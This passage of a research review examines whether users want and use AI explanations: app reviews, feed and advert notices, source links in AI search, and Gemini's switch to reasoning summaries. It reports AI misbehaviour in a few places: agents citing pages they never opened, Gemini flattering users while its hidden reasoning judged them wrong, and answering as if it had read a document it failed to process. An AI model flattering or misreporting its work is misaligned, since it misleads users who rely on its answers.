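Some of these complaints concern explanations. Netflix displayed a "match" percentage beside each film, a simple explanation feature. One reviewer wrote that "every movie I look at says 98% match" and asked how that could help anyone choose, which supports Apple's advice that a percentage gives people nothing to act on. Google Maps users complained that the app changed their chosen route "without telling" them. A larger group of 122 Netflix reviewers complained that films and shows lacked descriptions.

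The missing descriptions illustrate a baseline expectation. Several reviewers said that Netflix had just removed them, and few people would probably praise an app for having them. But a synopsis explains the film rather than why Netflix recommended it. The Netflix reviews also came from a single four-week period, so one recent change may have inflated the number of complaints. Eiband and colleagues argue that the main problems they found outlast any one update.

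The researchers then described the problems to 286 people in an online survey and asked those who had experienced them what would help. For problems with Facebook's choice of posts, respondents asked for more options to control the feed in 43 answers, chronological order by default in 20, and explanations, which notices such as "Why am I seeing this?" are meant to provide, in 18. Only three people had looked for an explanation themselves. For problems with choosing something to watch on Netflix, respondents asked for more information about the films in 50 answers, while only one participant reported following the match score.

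Eiband and colleagues conclude that people want control more than explanations, and that explanations should describe the recommended item rather than the process that selected it. The survey supports this for these four apps, though the participants were mostly young people recruited through university mailing lists and social media. Control and explanation also overlap more than this conclusion suggests. Some Google Maps users wanted the app to warn them early about a change of route, and others wanted it to ask permission. Both require the app to tell the driver what it is about to do.

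### 894,000 reviews of AI apps

By 2025 researchers could use language models to read many more reviews. In *What Users Value and Critique*, Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) collected reviews of 292 Google Play apps that advertise AI features. Meta's Llama model picked out 894,000 reviews that mentioned those features and reduced each one to short phrases labeled positive, negative or neutral. A clustering program then grouped similar phrases into 18 positive and 15 negative topics.

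Reviewers complained most often about scanning, in 62,598 reviews, and most often praised smart and personalised help, in 49,682. Two topics mention explanations. "Helpful Answer", which covers clear and reliable "Answers & Explanations", appeared in 46,886 reviews, and "AI understanding", described as "AI explanation and understanding limitations", in 29,450. None of the 33 topics is plainly about an app explaining itself, whether by giving its reasons, citing sources or naming the model that produced the answer.

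The praise in the first topic is probably for explanations of the subject being studied. Education apps accounted for 17% of the reviews, and the dataset includes homework helpers such as Brainly, which advertises step-by-step solutions. Complaints about "understanding limitations" could mean that the user didn't understand the AI or that the AI didn't understand the user. The second seems more likely for many of them, since the paper quotes a reviewer complaining that "the app keeps misunderstanding".

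Complaints about unexplained outputs could still be in the reviews, hidden because the instructions limited Llama to three words per phrase. Suppose one reviewer writes, "It solved my equation but never showed the steps," and another, "It rejected my photo and never said why." Llama could reduce both to "no explanation given", although the first reviewer wants the mathematics explained and the second wants the system's decision explained. No clustering method could then separate them. Three words are enough for some other complaints, such as "no sources cited".

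The clustering could have hidden those too. Chhetri and colleagues sorted 98,164 different negative phrases into only 15 groups, an average of about 6,500 per group. A few hundred phrases about missing sources would probably have ended up in a larger group, such as the one for answer quality. The researchers also told Llama to ignore anything unrelated to an app's listed AI features, so it may have discarded some remarks about openness before the clustering began.

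To check Llama's work, two people examined 213 extracted phrases with their labels and agreed that 92% were valid. This tested whether the phrases were accurate, but not whether Llama had missed other points in the same reviews. The lack of a topic on self-explanation is therefore decent evidence that it isn't among the biggest complaints about AI apps, but weak evidence that few people raise it. The researchers have released their data, and reading a few hundred of the 29,450 reviews in the "AI understanding" topic would help settle this.

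### Wrong answers and star ratings

None of these studies measures whether people who ask for an explanation give lower ratings. Unterbusch and colleagues counted explanation needs but didn't compare star ratings. The Graphmasters study collected star ratings but used the reviews to assign questions to teams. Eiband and colleagues analyzed only reviews with three stars or fewer.

A simple comparison wouldn't reveal much. Someone who asks what a symbol means may be happy with the app, like the reviewer who began "I like this app" before asking about something in red. Someone who asks why the app keeps crashing will probably give it one star because of the crashes rather than the lack of an explanation. A useful study would compare reviewers who had the same problem but differed in whether they had received an explanation.

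The closest available figures are for AI errors. *My AI is Lying to Me* (Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, 2025) searched about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps for reports of hallucinations, which are outputs that sound plausible but are false or make no sense. Keyword searches reduced these to about 20,000. Two researchers then read 1,000 that a scoring formula had ranked highest and confirmed 350 reports.

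Those 350 reviews averaged 1.8 stars, against 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI features without reporting such errors. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the formula favoured negative language and gave extra points to one- and two-star reviews. Wrong answers very likely lower ratings, but this comparison can't show by how much.

The study's estimate of how common the reports are has a similar problem. Massenon and colleagues counted reports in 350 of the 20,000 reviews, or 1.75%. But they had read only 1,000 of the reviews, and 35% of those contained a report. If the ranking worked as intended, the true share is between 1.75% and 35%.

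Plain factual errors made up 38% of the reports, nonsensical or irrelevant answers 25%, and invented details 15%. In two of the anonymised examples, a travel guide called Paris the capital of England and a recipe app invented a spice called "solar-salt". Both reviewers said the answer was wrong but didn't ask how the system arrived at it. A third reviewer had tried to check: "I think the AI just made up that story, I can't find it anywhere." A link to a source might have saved that person the search, though the reviewer didn't ask for one.

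All of these reviewers had noticed the mistake. Someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain about it and may well leave five stars, particularly if the app explained the answer convincingly. App reviews therefore can't show how often explanations lead to over-reliance, and a feature that increased over-reliance could improve an app's rating.

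## Feeds, adverts and recommendations: "Why am I seeing this?"

Social networks, video apps and streaming services often attach a short reason to their recommendations. Most people say they want such reasons, but on a Dutch news app that measured this, fewer than one in ten users looked at one. In the two best-documented live tests, adding reasons had little or no effect on what people opened or watched. Neither test's reported results cover the effect on satisfaction.

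### What the notices contain and how to reach them

Facebook introduced the notice "Why am I seeing this ad?" in 2014. According to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), the notice lists the advertiser's targeting choices, such as interests and location. In 2023 Facebook's owner, Meta, added a section on the user's past activity. Facebook has a similar notice for ordinary posts. When the post notice launched, Social Media Today reported that the reasons included the user's regular likes of the poster's other posts, the user's membership of a related group and the post's popularity.

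Meta announced in 2023 that it would extend the notice to Instagram's Explore page and to Reels, its short videos (DT Next, *Meta expands 'Why Am I Seeing This?' feature in Insta, FB Reels*). However, *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (2025) lists reels and suggested accounts among the Instagram recommendations that still have no explanation. Either the rollout was incomplete or the researchers missed the notice. They also found that X explained only its adverts.

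TikTok users open the share panel and tap a question mark to see why a video was recommended, according to TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022). Popular Science's *TikTok to tell users the ‘why’ behind ‘For You’* lists some of the possible reasons: the video resembles others the user has interacted with, comes from an account they follow, or is popular in their region.

Netflix has tested showing a reason alongside a recommended title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that describes the recommendation as a funny holiday romance "much like *My Secret Santa*", a film the member has already watched.

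The companies' stated aims differ somewhat. TikTok wants people to understand why it recommended a video and to stay in control. Netflix wants to help members discover titles and to build trust. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave a more defensive reason in Platformer's *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed*. He said users can't see the ranking system at work, which leaves room for "the worst fears and the worst suspicions". At the same time, Meta published 22 "system cards" that describe in plain language how its feeds choose and rank posts. Platformer expected most users would never see them.

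### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. The Act doesn't require a reason beside every post, and the law firm Freshfields notes that platforms needn't disclose every parameter. The largest platforms must also offer a recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. The rule for adverts is stricter, because Article 26 requires platforms to make information about the main targeting parameters directly accessible from the advert.

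In November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's feed. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The dispute is about repeated exposure to content about topics such as sadness and self-harm, and whether TikTok properly assessed and limited that risk, rather than how well TikTok explains its videos.

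### What users say when someone shows them a notice

The most detailed interviews are now eight years old. For *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising*, Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues (2018) asked 32 people around San Francisco to look at adverts on their own devices. Only five knew that advert explanations existed.

Participants complained most about vagueness. Twenty were confused by notices that mentioned "browsing activity" or "interests" without saying which. One objected that such a notice "doesn't tell you why it's that specific ad". Twenty-two preferred explanations that named specific facts, such as an age range, a location and a website they had visited.

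But they didn't want every fact. Four people found it creepy when a notice named the exact products they had looked at. When participants wrote their own explanations, some left out things they knew the advertiser had used. One man had aimed an imaginary advert at young music fans who rented their homes and had a certain income, but his explanation mentioned only youth and music. Seven participants also found vague notices creepy, and some took the vagueness as a sign that advertisers were reading their private emails. This gives some support to Clegg's argument, but it also means that a poor explanation can increase the suspicions it was supposed to reduce.

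Eslami and colleagues then showed participants the interests that Facebook had inferred about them. Many of these were wrong, but 23 of the 32 people tried to justify the mistakes. One man guessed that Facebook had given him an interest in Minneapolis because he liked the musician Prince. Seven blamed themselves for giving the system poor data. If people try to justify even wrong inferences, their acceptance of an explanation is weak evidence that it is correct.

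Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) had a similar result in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, an experiment that tested several ways of explaining how Facebook's feed works. All of the explanations made participants more aware of how the feed worked and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control it. The explanations were less helpful for judging whether the feed's output was correct.

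The more recent *Understanding the “Why”* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) used written scenarios to compare how 120 people rated the explanations on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants generally found the explanations satisfactory, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. People who knew more about algorithms gave higher ratings, perhaps because they could fill in what a short notice leaves out. This knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. The ratings don't show that the notices have improved since 2018, because people reading a scenario can't compare the stated reason with their own behaviour, as the San Francisco participants could.

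In *More Than Justifications*, an analysis of 586 open-ended answers from news readers, most participants said that knowing where a news item came from was important for trusting the recommender. More than half were inclined to switch personalisation off. Similarly, the app-store research found that users of Facebook and Netflix asked for control more than for explanations.

### Whether the reasons are true

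Ordinary users have few ways to check whether a notice is accurate. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, ran automated accounts on TikTok and compared the app's reasons with what each account had done. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. Some generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country, always appeared.

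TikTok may have fixed this since. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* tried to reproduce earlier audits of the app's recommender and found that results from a single audit often hold only for a short time, so the 34% is best treated as a past result.

An earlier audit found that Facebook's advert explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading, according to Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. The auditors worried that advertisers could exploit the gaps. For example, an advertiser might target smartphone owners who are interested in a particular illness. If Facebook's explanation mentions only the smartphone, it is true but leaves out the sensitive interest in the illness. Facebook told Quartz that it aims to catch malicious advertisers by reviewing adverts before they run.

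### A generic reason and a specific one

Researchers can also judge notices by how useful they are. *Behind the Feed* (2026) classifies them by where they appear, how much effort they take to reach, how specific they are and what the user can do next. It deliberately does not assess whether they are faithful. Suppose TikTok recommends a video about baking sourdough bread. The auditors recorded the first two reasons below, and the third is invented.

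| Reason | What the user can check | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| "This video is popular in your country" | Almost nothing without TikTok's viewing figures | Nothing about the reason itself |
| "You commented on similar videos" | Whether they have ever commented, but not what counts as "similar" | Their commenting, though they must guess which videos matter |
| "You watched four sourdough videos to the end this week" | The number, against their viewing history | They can skip the next few, or filter out the hashtag |

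The generic reason would also be true of thousands of popular videos that TikTok didn't recommend, so it barely explains why TikTok chose this one. It is also very hard to disprove. Mousavi and colleagues could show that the reason about comments was false only because it was specific enough to check, so a company that fears embarrassment has an incentive to give vague reasons.

The third reason is the most useful, but some people would find it creepy, as with the adverts that named exact products. Also, although users could confirm that they had watched four sourdough videos, they couldn't confirm that this was why TikTok recommended a fifth.

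### How many people look

The Dutch news app Blendle sold individual articles and gave each user a personalised selection every day. ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 541 Blendle users for *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?* (2017), and 120 replied. When asked whether they would find it useful to know why Blendle had chosen an article, 65 said yes, 24 said somewhat, 26 said no and 5 didn't know. People who care about explanations were probably more likely to reply, so the true share of users who wanted them may well be lower.

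Respondents also rated five formats on trust and satisfaction. A bar chart of the reasons scored highest on trust, at 3.5 out of 5, and lowest on satisfaction, at 3.2, but none of the differences between formats remained significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

The team then ran a 24-day test on all of Blendle's users. One randomly chosen group could read a reason for each article by hovering over a small "i" icon, and the other group was given no reasons. Only 9.8% of the people who could see reasons ever looked at one. Among those who opened an article, 1.08% had looked at its reason in the preceding two minutes. The reason they saw most often was an impersonal one, that the editors considered the article one of the day's best, probably in large part because those articles were at the top of the page.

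Blendle was a small service with an inconspicuous icon, so its figures may not apply to Facebook or TikTok. Neither company seems to have published its own figures, but they could well be low, because TikTok's notice takes more effort to reach than Blendle's did and most of Eslami's participants didn't know that advert notices existed.

### What happened when services added reasons

Blendle users in the group with reasons opened 0.33% more articles, a difference well within chance (p = 0.77). But only about a tenth of the group looked at the reasons, so the result is weak evidence about whether reasons work when people read them. If looking at a reason led someone to open 10% more articles, the group's average would rise by only about 1%. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the rise would have had to exceed about 2% to be significant. Ter Hoeve and colleagues reach much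 the same conclusion and suggest that a more prominent design might give a different result.

The reasons came from simple rules of thumb, not from the ranking system. "Because you often read about politics" could be true of a reader without being why the article was selected for them. A follow-up paper, *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues, 2018), proposed a method for explaining the ranking itself.

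Netflix ran a far larger test in its mobile app, comparing explanations with no explanations across tens of millions of members for five weeks. Among members with explanations, the share of viewing spent on titles new to them was 0.2% higher, and the share of sessions that ended with them playing something was 0.3% higher, both in relative terms. If 500 of every 1,000 sessions had ended in a play without explanations, the second increase would mean one or two more plays per 1,000 sessions. Kong and colleagues say that changes of this size are meaningful for such a feature, and across so many members they add up to a lot of viewing.

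It is less clear whether the text worked because it explained the recommendation. A language model wrote the explanations from information about the recommended title and one the member had watched, and another model picked the best fit for each member. So the text describes a resemblance between the two titles, which may or may not be why the system made the recommendation. The text also tells the member what the recommended title is like. The control group saw no text, so the test can't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of adding a short, appealing description. Netflix could have separated them by adding a third group that saw "a funny holiday romance" without the comparison.

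Meta's *How Spotify is using Llama to create personalized recommendations* (2024) claims that people were four times more likely to engage with a creator's content when Spotify gave context for the recommendation. Meta has an interest in this claim because it makes Llama, the language model Spotify used. A more careful summary by the software company ZenML puts the increase at "up to" four times in some cases and attributes it to explanations with meaningful details about the artist or music. It says the effect was strongest for niche content. This may be because listeners who don't know an artist get more from an explanation than fans do.

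### Why more clicks don't show understanding

A click shows that something persuaded the user to open an item. Users understand a recommendation if they can work out why it appeared, and perhaps predict what will happen if they change their behaviour. An explanation can increase clicks without improving understanding, and vice versa. A false reason may make a film sound appealing, for example. If a member who hated *My Secret Santa* reads that a new film is much like it, they can skip a film they would probably dislike, but Netflix would record one fewer play.

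A better experiment would give one group real reasons and another group plausible but incorrect ones. If both kinds of reason raised viewing equally, the benefit would come from persuasion. The researchers could also ask people to predict which of two actions would change their recommendations, and check whether they were right.

Giving people better information can reduce the response a company wants. The Intercept (2018) reported on an experiment that displayed explanations alongside targeted adverts, so people didn't have to find the right button. The adverts became less effective when the explanation revealed that the advertiser had tracked people across websites. A company choosing explanations by click rate alone would have dropped that one, even though it told people something they evidently cared about.

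## AI search: source links beside the answer

AI search engines answer a question in prose and put links to web pages beside the answer. Users tend to prefer answers with more links, apparently even when the linked pages don't support the claims. Links also slightly raise the trust users report, and one bad link among them makes little difference. But people rarely open the links. In browsing data from March 2025, people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary.

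### How an answer gets its links

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results, are probably the most widely seen example. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes how they work. The search engine retrieves web pages that seem relevant, a language model writes a summary from them, and the results page links to sources as evidence. The links are meant to let users trace every claim to a page.

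Suppose someone asks how often adults need a tetanus booster, and the summary reads "every ten years", with a link to a health agency. The link only partly explains the answer. It shows the reader where to check the claim, but not how the system used the page to write it or whether the page gives that figure.

Google doesn't fully explain how it chooses the pages cited in AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited there were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same query. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the displayed links as a complete record of what a system retrieved.

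An AI system can cite a page without opening it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) examined five agents that search the web and write reports, and found that all of them cited mostly from search results. Two systems using OpenAI's search tool opened between 9% and 30% of the links they cited, depending on the system and the test. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 fetched the full page for at most 3.5% of the links they cited. A reader who assumes that the agent read the whole page will usually be wrong, but the cited claims may still be well supported, because search results can contain much of a page's text.

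### Votes between pairs of answers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks through a public website where people typed a question, received answers from two unnamed AI search models, and could vote for the one they preferred. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries, and only about a fifth of their prompts asked for a simple fact.

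To estimate the effect of citations, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength score and predicts votes from the difference between two scores. They added a term for the difference in citation count:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (difference in citations, on a standardised scale)

The estimate for β was 0.209, which is statistically significant. Suppose two equally strong models answer a question about heat pumps, A with eight links and B with three, and this gap equals one unit on the scale. A's odds of winning are then e^0.209, or 1.23 to 1, so A should win about 55% of such votes instead of 50%. That advantage equals about 36 points on the site's leaderboard, roughly the gap between the first and fourth models.

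The researchers then checked whether the links supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the cited page and labelled it supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The estimated effect on votes was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. At those estimates, A should win 57.1% of the votes if its extra links support what it wrote about old houses, and 56.8% if they lead to irrelevant pages. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, either because some voters noticed the problem or because the sample was too small to detect an effect.

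These are correlations, and answers with more links may be better in other ways. Longer answers also won more often, with an estimate of 0.334, and they have more room for links. The citation estimates don't appear to adjust for length. Length could explain why irrelevant links look as helpful as supporting ones, since long answers tend to have more of both. The correlation with citation count was largest for requests for analysis and not significant for practical guidance, such as debugging.

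A side experiment by Miroyan and colleagues provides weak evidence that visible links matter. On a general chat site, they compared one Gemini model with and without web search, and hid the links. The search version won 143 votes and the other version 156, with 245 ties. On Search Arena, where links were visible, search models beat the version without search by 126 votes to 90. However, users of the two sites asked different kinds of questions, and the second comparison included other companies' models.

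### Trust in answers with good and bad links

A randomised experiment avoids the problem of length, because everyone can read the same text. For *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 US adults read Google's AI answers to nine queries in spring 2024, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of 814 saw the answers without links, and another of 785 saw them with clickable links. Other groups saw different features or a traditional search format. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. The trust score was the average of the five ratings, with bias reversed.

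Links raised trust by 0.091 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and made people slightly more willing to share the answer with a friend. The main regression probably overstates how certain the gain in trust is, because its standard errors are calculated as if one person's nine ratings were independent. When Li and Aral instead reshuffled the group assignments at random, the p-value was 0.03, which is decent evidence of a small effect.

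The researchers tested bad links on seven of the nine queries. Each person in the links group saw one bad link in three of these answers, chosen at random, and only valid links in the other four. The bad link was broken for five of the queries and led to an irrelevant page for the other two. A bad link lowered trust by 0.021 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.01, so a bad link probably cancelled no more than about half the gain from having links.

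Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. That goes further than their experiment, because the other links in each answer were still valid, so it doesn't show how people would react if every link failed. The result for irrelevant pages comes from only two queries and is too imprecise to rule out that a single irrelevant link cancelled the whole gain in trust.

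It isn't clear how many participants tried the links. People in the links group spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made 0.3 more clicks, but the software counted every click on the page, including those on the rating questions.

Another group saw coloured highlighting instead of links. Green meant Google had found web content similar to a statement, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, although it shows more clearly than a row of links which statements to check. A general explanation of how AI search works had no measurable effect on trust.

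Neither study measured how satisfied people were with the links themselves or showed whether links work better than other explanations, though a separate experiment has compared references with step-by-step reasoning.

### How often people open the links

People seldom click the sources cited in Google's AI answers, although Google's introduction to the answers called them a "jumping-off point" for exploring the web. Li and Aral adapted that introduction for the group that received an explanation. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and people clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages.

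Users also clicked ordinary results less often when a page had a summary, doing so in 8% of visits compared with 15% when there was none. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without. These differences remained when the researchers accounted for the length and form of the query, but the data are observational and can't establish that the summaries caused them.

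The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links in each summary. They also collected the results pages in April, after the searches, when Google may have been citing different sources. But even if they missed two clicks for every one they recorded, the rate would be only 3%.

More recent figures are less complete. By early December 2026, Google had begun telling website owners how often people click through from its AI features. Some owners report lower rates than in ordinary search, some the same and some higher (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*). *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) describes a check of ten sites, where the combined rate was under half that of web search. These rates measure clicks to particular sites, so they aren't directly comparable with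 Pew's 1% of visits.

Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users in a UK Ipsos survey said they click through to links. Pew's figure is for a different product, but the two could both be right even for the same product, because someone who opens one link a month could truthfully say they click through and still ignore nearly all the links they see. The survey was for a publishers' association, whose members lose money when people don't click.

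Clicks are also an ambiguous sign of satisfaction. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that a long visit to a page after an AI summary could mean that the summary left out something important or that it made the reader curious. They collected 6,589 searches in which users rated an AI summary and gave reasons. One person searched for "Conference poster layout", had the summary on screen for 43 seconds, and then searched for a colour scheme. The complaint they selected was that the summary was too wordy, although their behaviour suggested that they hadn't found what they wanted.

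Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overview summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without raising reported satisfaction. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,000 users, which found that people dislike AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and that it sends fewer clicks to websites. Both products change much more than the links, so neither result shows whether users like having sources.

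### Missing, broken and unsupportive sources

Complaints about citations are hard to count because the large app-store studies had no separate category for them. Audits can show how often users have grounds for complaint, but not how many users complain.

The largest recent audit is by Xu and colleagues, who ran 55,393 trending queries through Google in March and April 2026. The queries produced 7,583 AI Overviews, each with at least one link and typically with eight. The researchers used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the cited pages. In the model's assessment, the pages supported 89.0% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%. None of the pages the model could read addressed another 7.0%, and the pages contradicted one another on the remaining 1.4%.

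One summary said Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of the cited pages mentioned. Another described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but a cited page said the spacecraft would only loop around it.

The audit passed a claim if any of the cited pages supported it, which is a lenient standard because a user might have to open several links to find the right one. It also left out YouTube and social networks, which Google cites often, so it may have counted some claims as unsupported when they came from a video.

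Most people would never notice when a cited source doesn't support a claim. If users opened a source in 1% of visits and checked one claim at random each time, then with 11% of claims unsupported, they would find a problem in only about one visit in 900. So a low number of complaints would be poor evidence that citations are reliable.

Bad citations also appeared in Li and Aral's materials. They left two of the nine queries out of the bad-link test because Google's original answers, collected in January 2024, were already faulty. One answer about fighting inflation recommended tax cuts and more government spending, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

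Some AI answers have no source links. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that the share of queries that triggered citations ranged from 80.8% on Google AI to 100% on Grok and Perplexity. Every AI Overview that Xu and colleagues collected had a link, so Google's lower figure may partly reflect queries that produced no AI answer. According to Search Engine Land, ChatGPT searches the web when the user asks for sources, when the question is about recent events or when the model's confidence is low. Otherwise it answers from what it learned in training and has no retrieved page to link to.

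### Whether unopened links are useful

A defender of source links could reply that they are useful even when users don't click them. Few people read the footnotes in a history book, but footnotes still reassure readers that the author did some research, and the risk that someone will check them may deter the author from making things up.

In AI search too, requiring a model to cite a page for each claim may deter it from making claims it can't support. A few users can also check sources for everyone else. If Google displays the same wrong answer 10,000 times, a 1% click rate would send about 100 people to a source, and one of them might report the mistake. Links also help outside researchers, such as Xu and colleagues, who needed the links in Google's summaries to test whether its sources supported its claims.

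Using links to reassure users is harder to defend, because reassurance helps them only if answers with links are more likely to be right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested several chatbots instructed to cite their sources and found that higher citation rates were not associated with greater accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, 84.7%, but ranked third for accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time. Because the study compared different models, it doesn't rule out that requiring links makes a given model more accurate.

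Researchers could test that by giving one model the same questions twice, once requiring a source for every claim and once not. They could then remove the links and have people who don't know which answers had them count the errors. To test whether public checking helps, a search company could hide the links on a random selection of queries and compare how quickly users report mistakes with and without them.

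To test whether the reassurance people get from links is deserved, an experiment would need to vary both whether the answer is right and whether it has links. Li and Aral varied only the links. The reassurance would be deserved if links led people to accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. Researchers could also ask people to rate their satisfaction before and after telling them which answers were wrong, to find out whether any increase in satisfaction from the links lasts.

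## Gemini: replacing the model's reasoning with a summary

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Until May 2025, people could read Gemini's full working in AI Studio, Google's website for developers to try its models. Google then replaced it with a summary, and dozens of users complained that they had lost their best way of finding out why an answer had gone wrong. Google replied that very few people read the working in its consumer app. Both could well be right, because AI Studio and the consumer app have different users. Research on similar models only partly supports some users' claim that the working shows what the model "truly thinks". The working often contains things that the answer leaves out, but it also omits things that influenced the answer.

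### How chatbots came to show their reasoning

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. Developers train reasoning models to write out their work at length before answering, so that the answer can build on it. Raw reasoning is this text exactly as the model wrote it, including false starts. A reasoning summary is a shorter version, written by a model, that the product shows instead.

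Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draft an email moving a meeting to "next Friday". The raw reasoning might show that the phrase could mean either of two dates and that the model used the earlier one. The summary might just read "Working out the new date". Only the raw reasoning would let the user catch a wrong date before reading the email.

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, and showed a summary. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of, say, manipulating the user. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so it wouldn't train the reasoning to follow its content rules. It didn't want users to see reasoning without that training. It acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages and said it was teaching the model to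 repeat any useful ideas in the answer. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called the decision "a big step backwards" for developers, who could no longer see key details of how the model had handled a complex prompt.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which displayed all of its reasoning. Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* called this a surprise hit and compared R1 to an assistant who, before starting a task, tells you what they think you want and how they plan to do it. But R1 was also free, about as good as o1, and made in China, which many Americans thought was far behind, so its popularity is weak evidence that people wanted to read its reasoning.

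Within weeks, OpenAI began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, the company said users had told it that understanding the reasoning helped them make decisions and trust the answers. The new text was still a summary. OpenAI removed unsafe content, simplified complex ideas and translated the text for people who don't speak English. TechRadar's AI editor much preferred it to the old version, but several users on X asked for the full text.

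Visible reasoning also helps to sell a model. Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who recalled that when he briefed people on o1 before its release, watching the reasoning appear live was usually what convinced them that the model was important.

### What users lost in May 2025

Before its I/O conference in May 2025, Google still showed Gemini's raw reasoning in AI Studio but had stopped sending it through its API, the connection that lets other companies' software use the model. At the conference, Google introduced summaries in both places. This helped developers using the API, who had been getting no reasoning at all, but people using AI Studio lost the raw reasoning. They filled a thread on Google's developer forum, called *Massive Regression*, with complaints.

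Many of these users had used the raw reasoning to spot early on when the model had misread a request. One had often noticed the model subtly misunderstanding a question, or failing to process a document and then answering as if it had. Another said getting anything useful now took up to five minutes instead of seconds, because they had to wait for the finished answer.

Others used the raw reasoning to improve their prompts. A user in *Massive Regression* said it very often revealed wrong assumptions that the final answer often didn't mention, including some the model had made because the user had left out crucial context. A developer who could see the reasoning could find the assumption, add the missing fact to the prompt and try again. One subscriber wanted to check that Gemini was reading and following custom instructions every time it responded.

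Some people read the reasoning to learn. One compared it to a mini-tutorial in structured thinking, and another had followed it while the model wrote code. They valued it largely as an explanation of the subject, like the worked steps in a homework app, so it could help them even if it misdescribed how the model reached its answer.

Several users complained that Gemini's answers flattered them, and they valued the reasoning because it contained candid criticism of their work. One user found it most useful when it included both a judgment that they were clearly wrong and a plan to praise them anyway. Another said that reading the reasoning had felt "like we were thinking together", and that Gemini no longer seemed like a conversation partner without it.

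Users also disliked the summaries, which they called repetitive and patronising. One user in *Massive Regression* said the summaries were often wrong because the model that wrote them misread the raw reasoning. But this user could no longer see the raw reasoning, so they had probably inferred the errors from mismatches between the summary and the answer. Those mismatches could also occur if the raw reasoning itself didn't match the answer.

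### Likes and cancellations

The thread's opening post received 107 likes. Other users' posts on the first page received 10 to 40, while no post on the fourth page received more than 15. Fewer people probably read that far, so we can't tell from the likes which complaints were most popular.

The likes can't show how common the complaints were among Gemini users either. One person can like twenty posts, and a thread like this mostly attracts unhappy people, including one participant who had created an account just to protest.

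A handful of users said they had cancelled their subscriptions or would not renew them. Only Google could check this against its records, and even a real rise in cancellations would be hard to attribute to the summaries, because Google had recently replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with one that many people in the thread thought was worse. Some users blamed the summaries for poor answers, but the new model may have caused these, or the answers may only have seemed worse because users could no longer see the reasoning.

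### Google's reply

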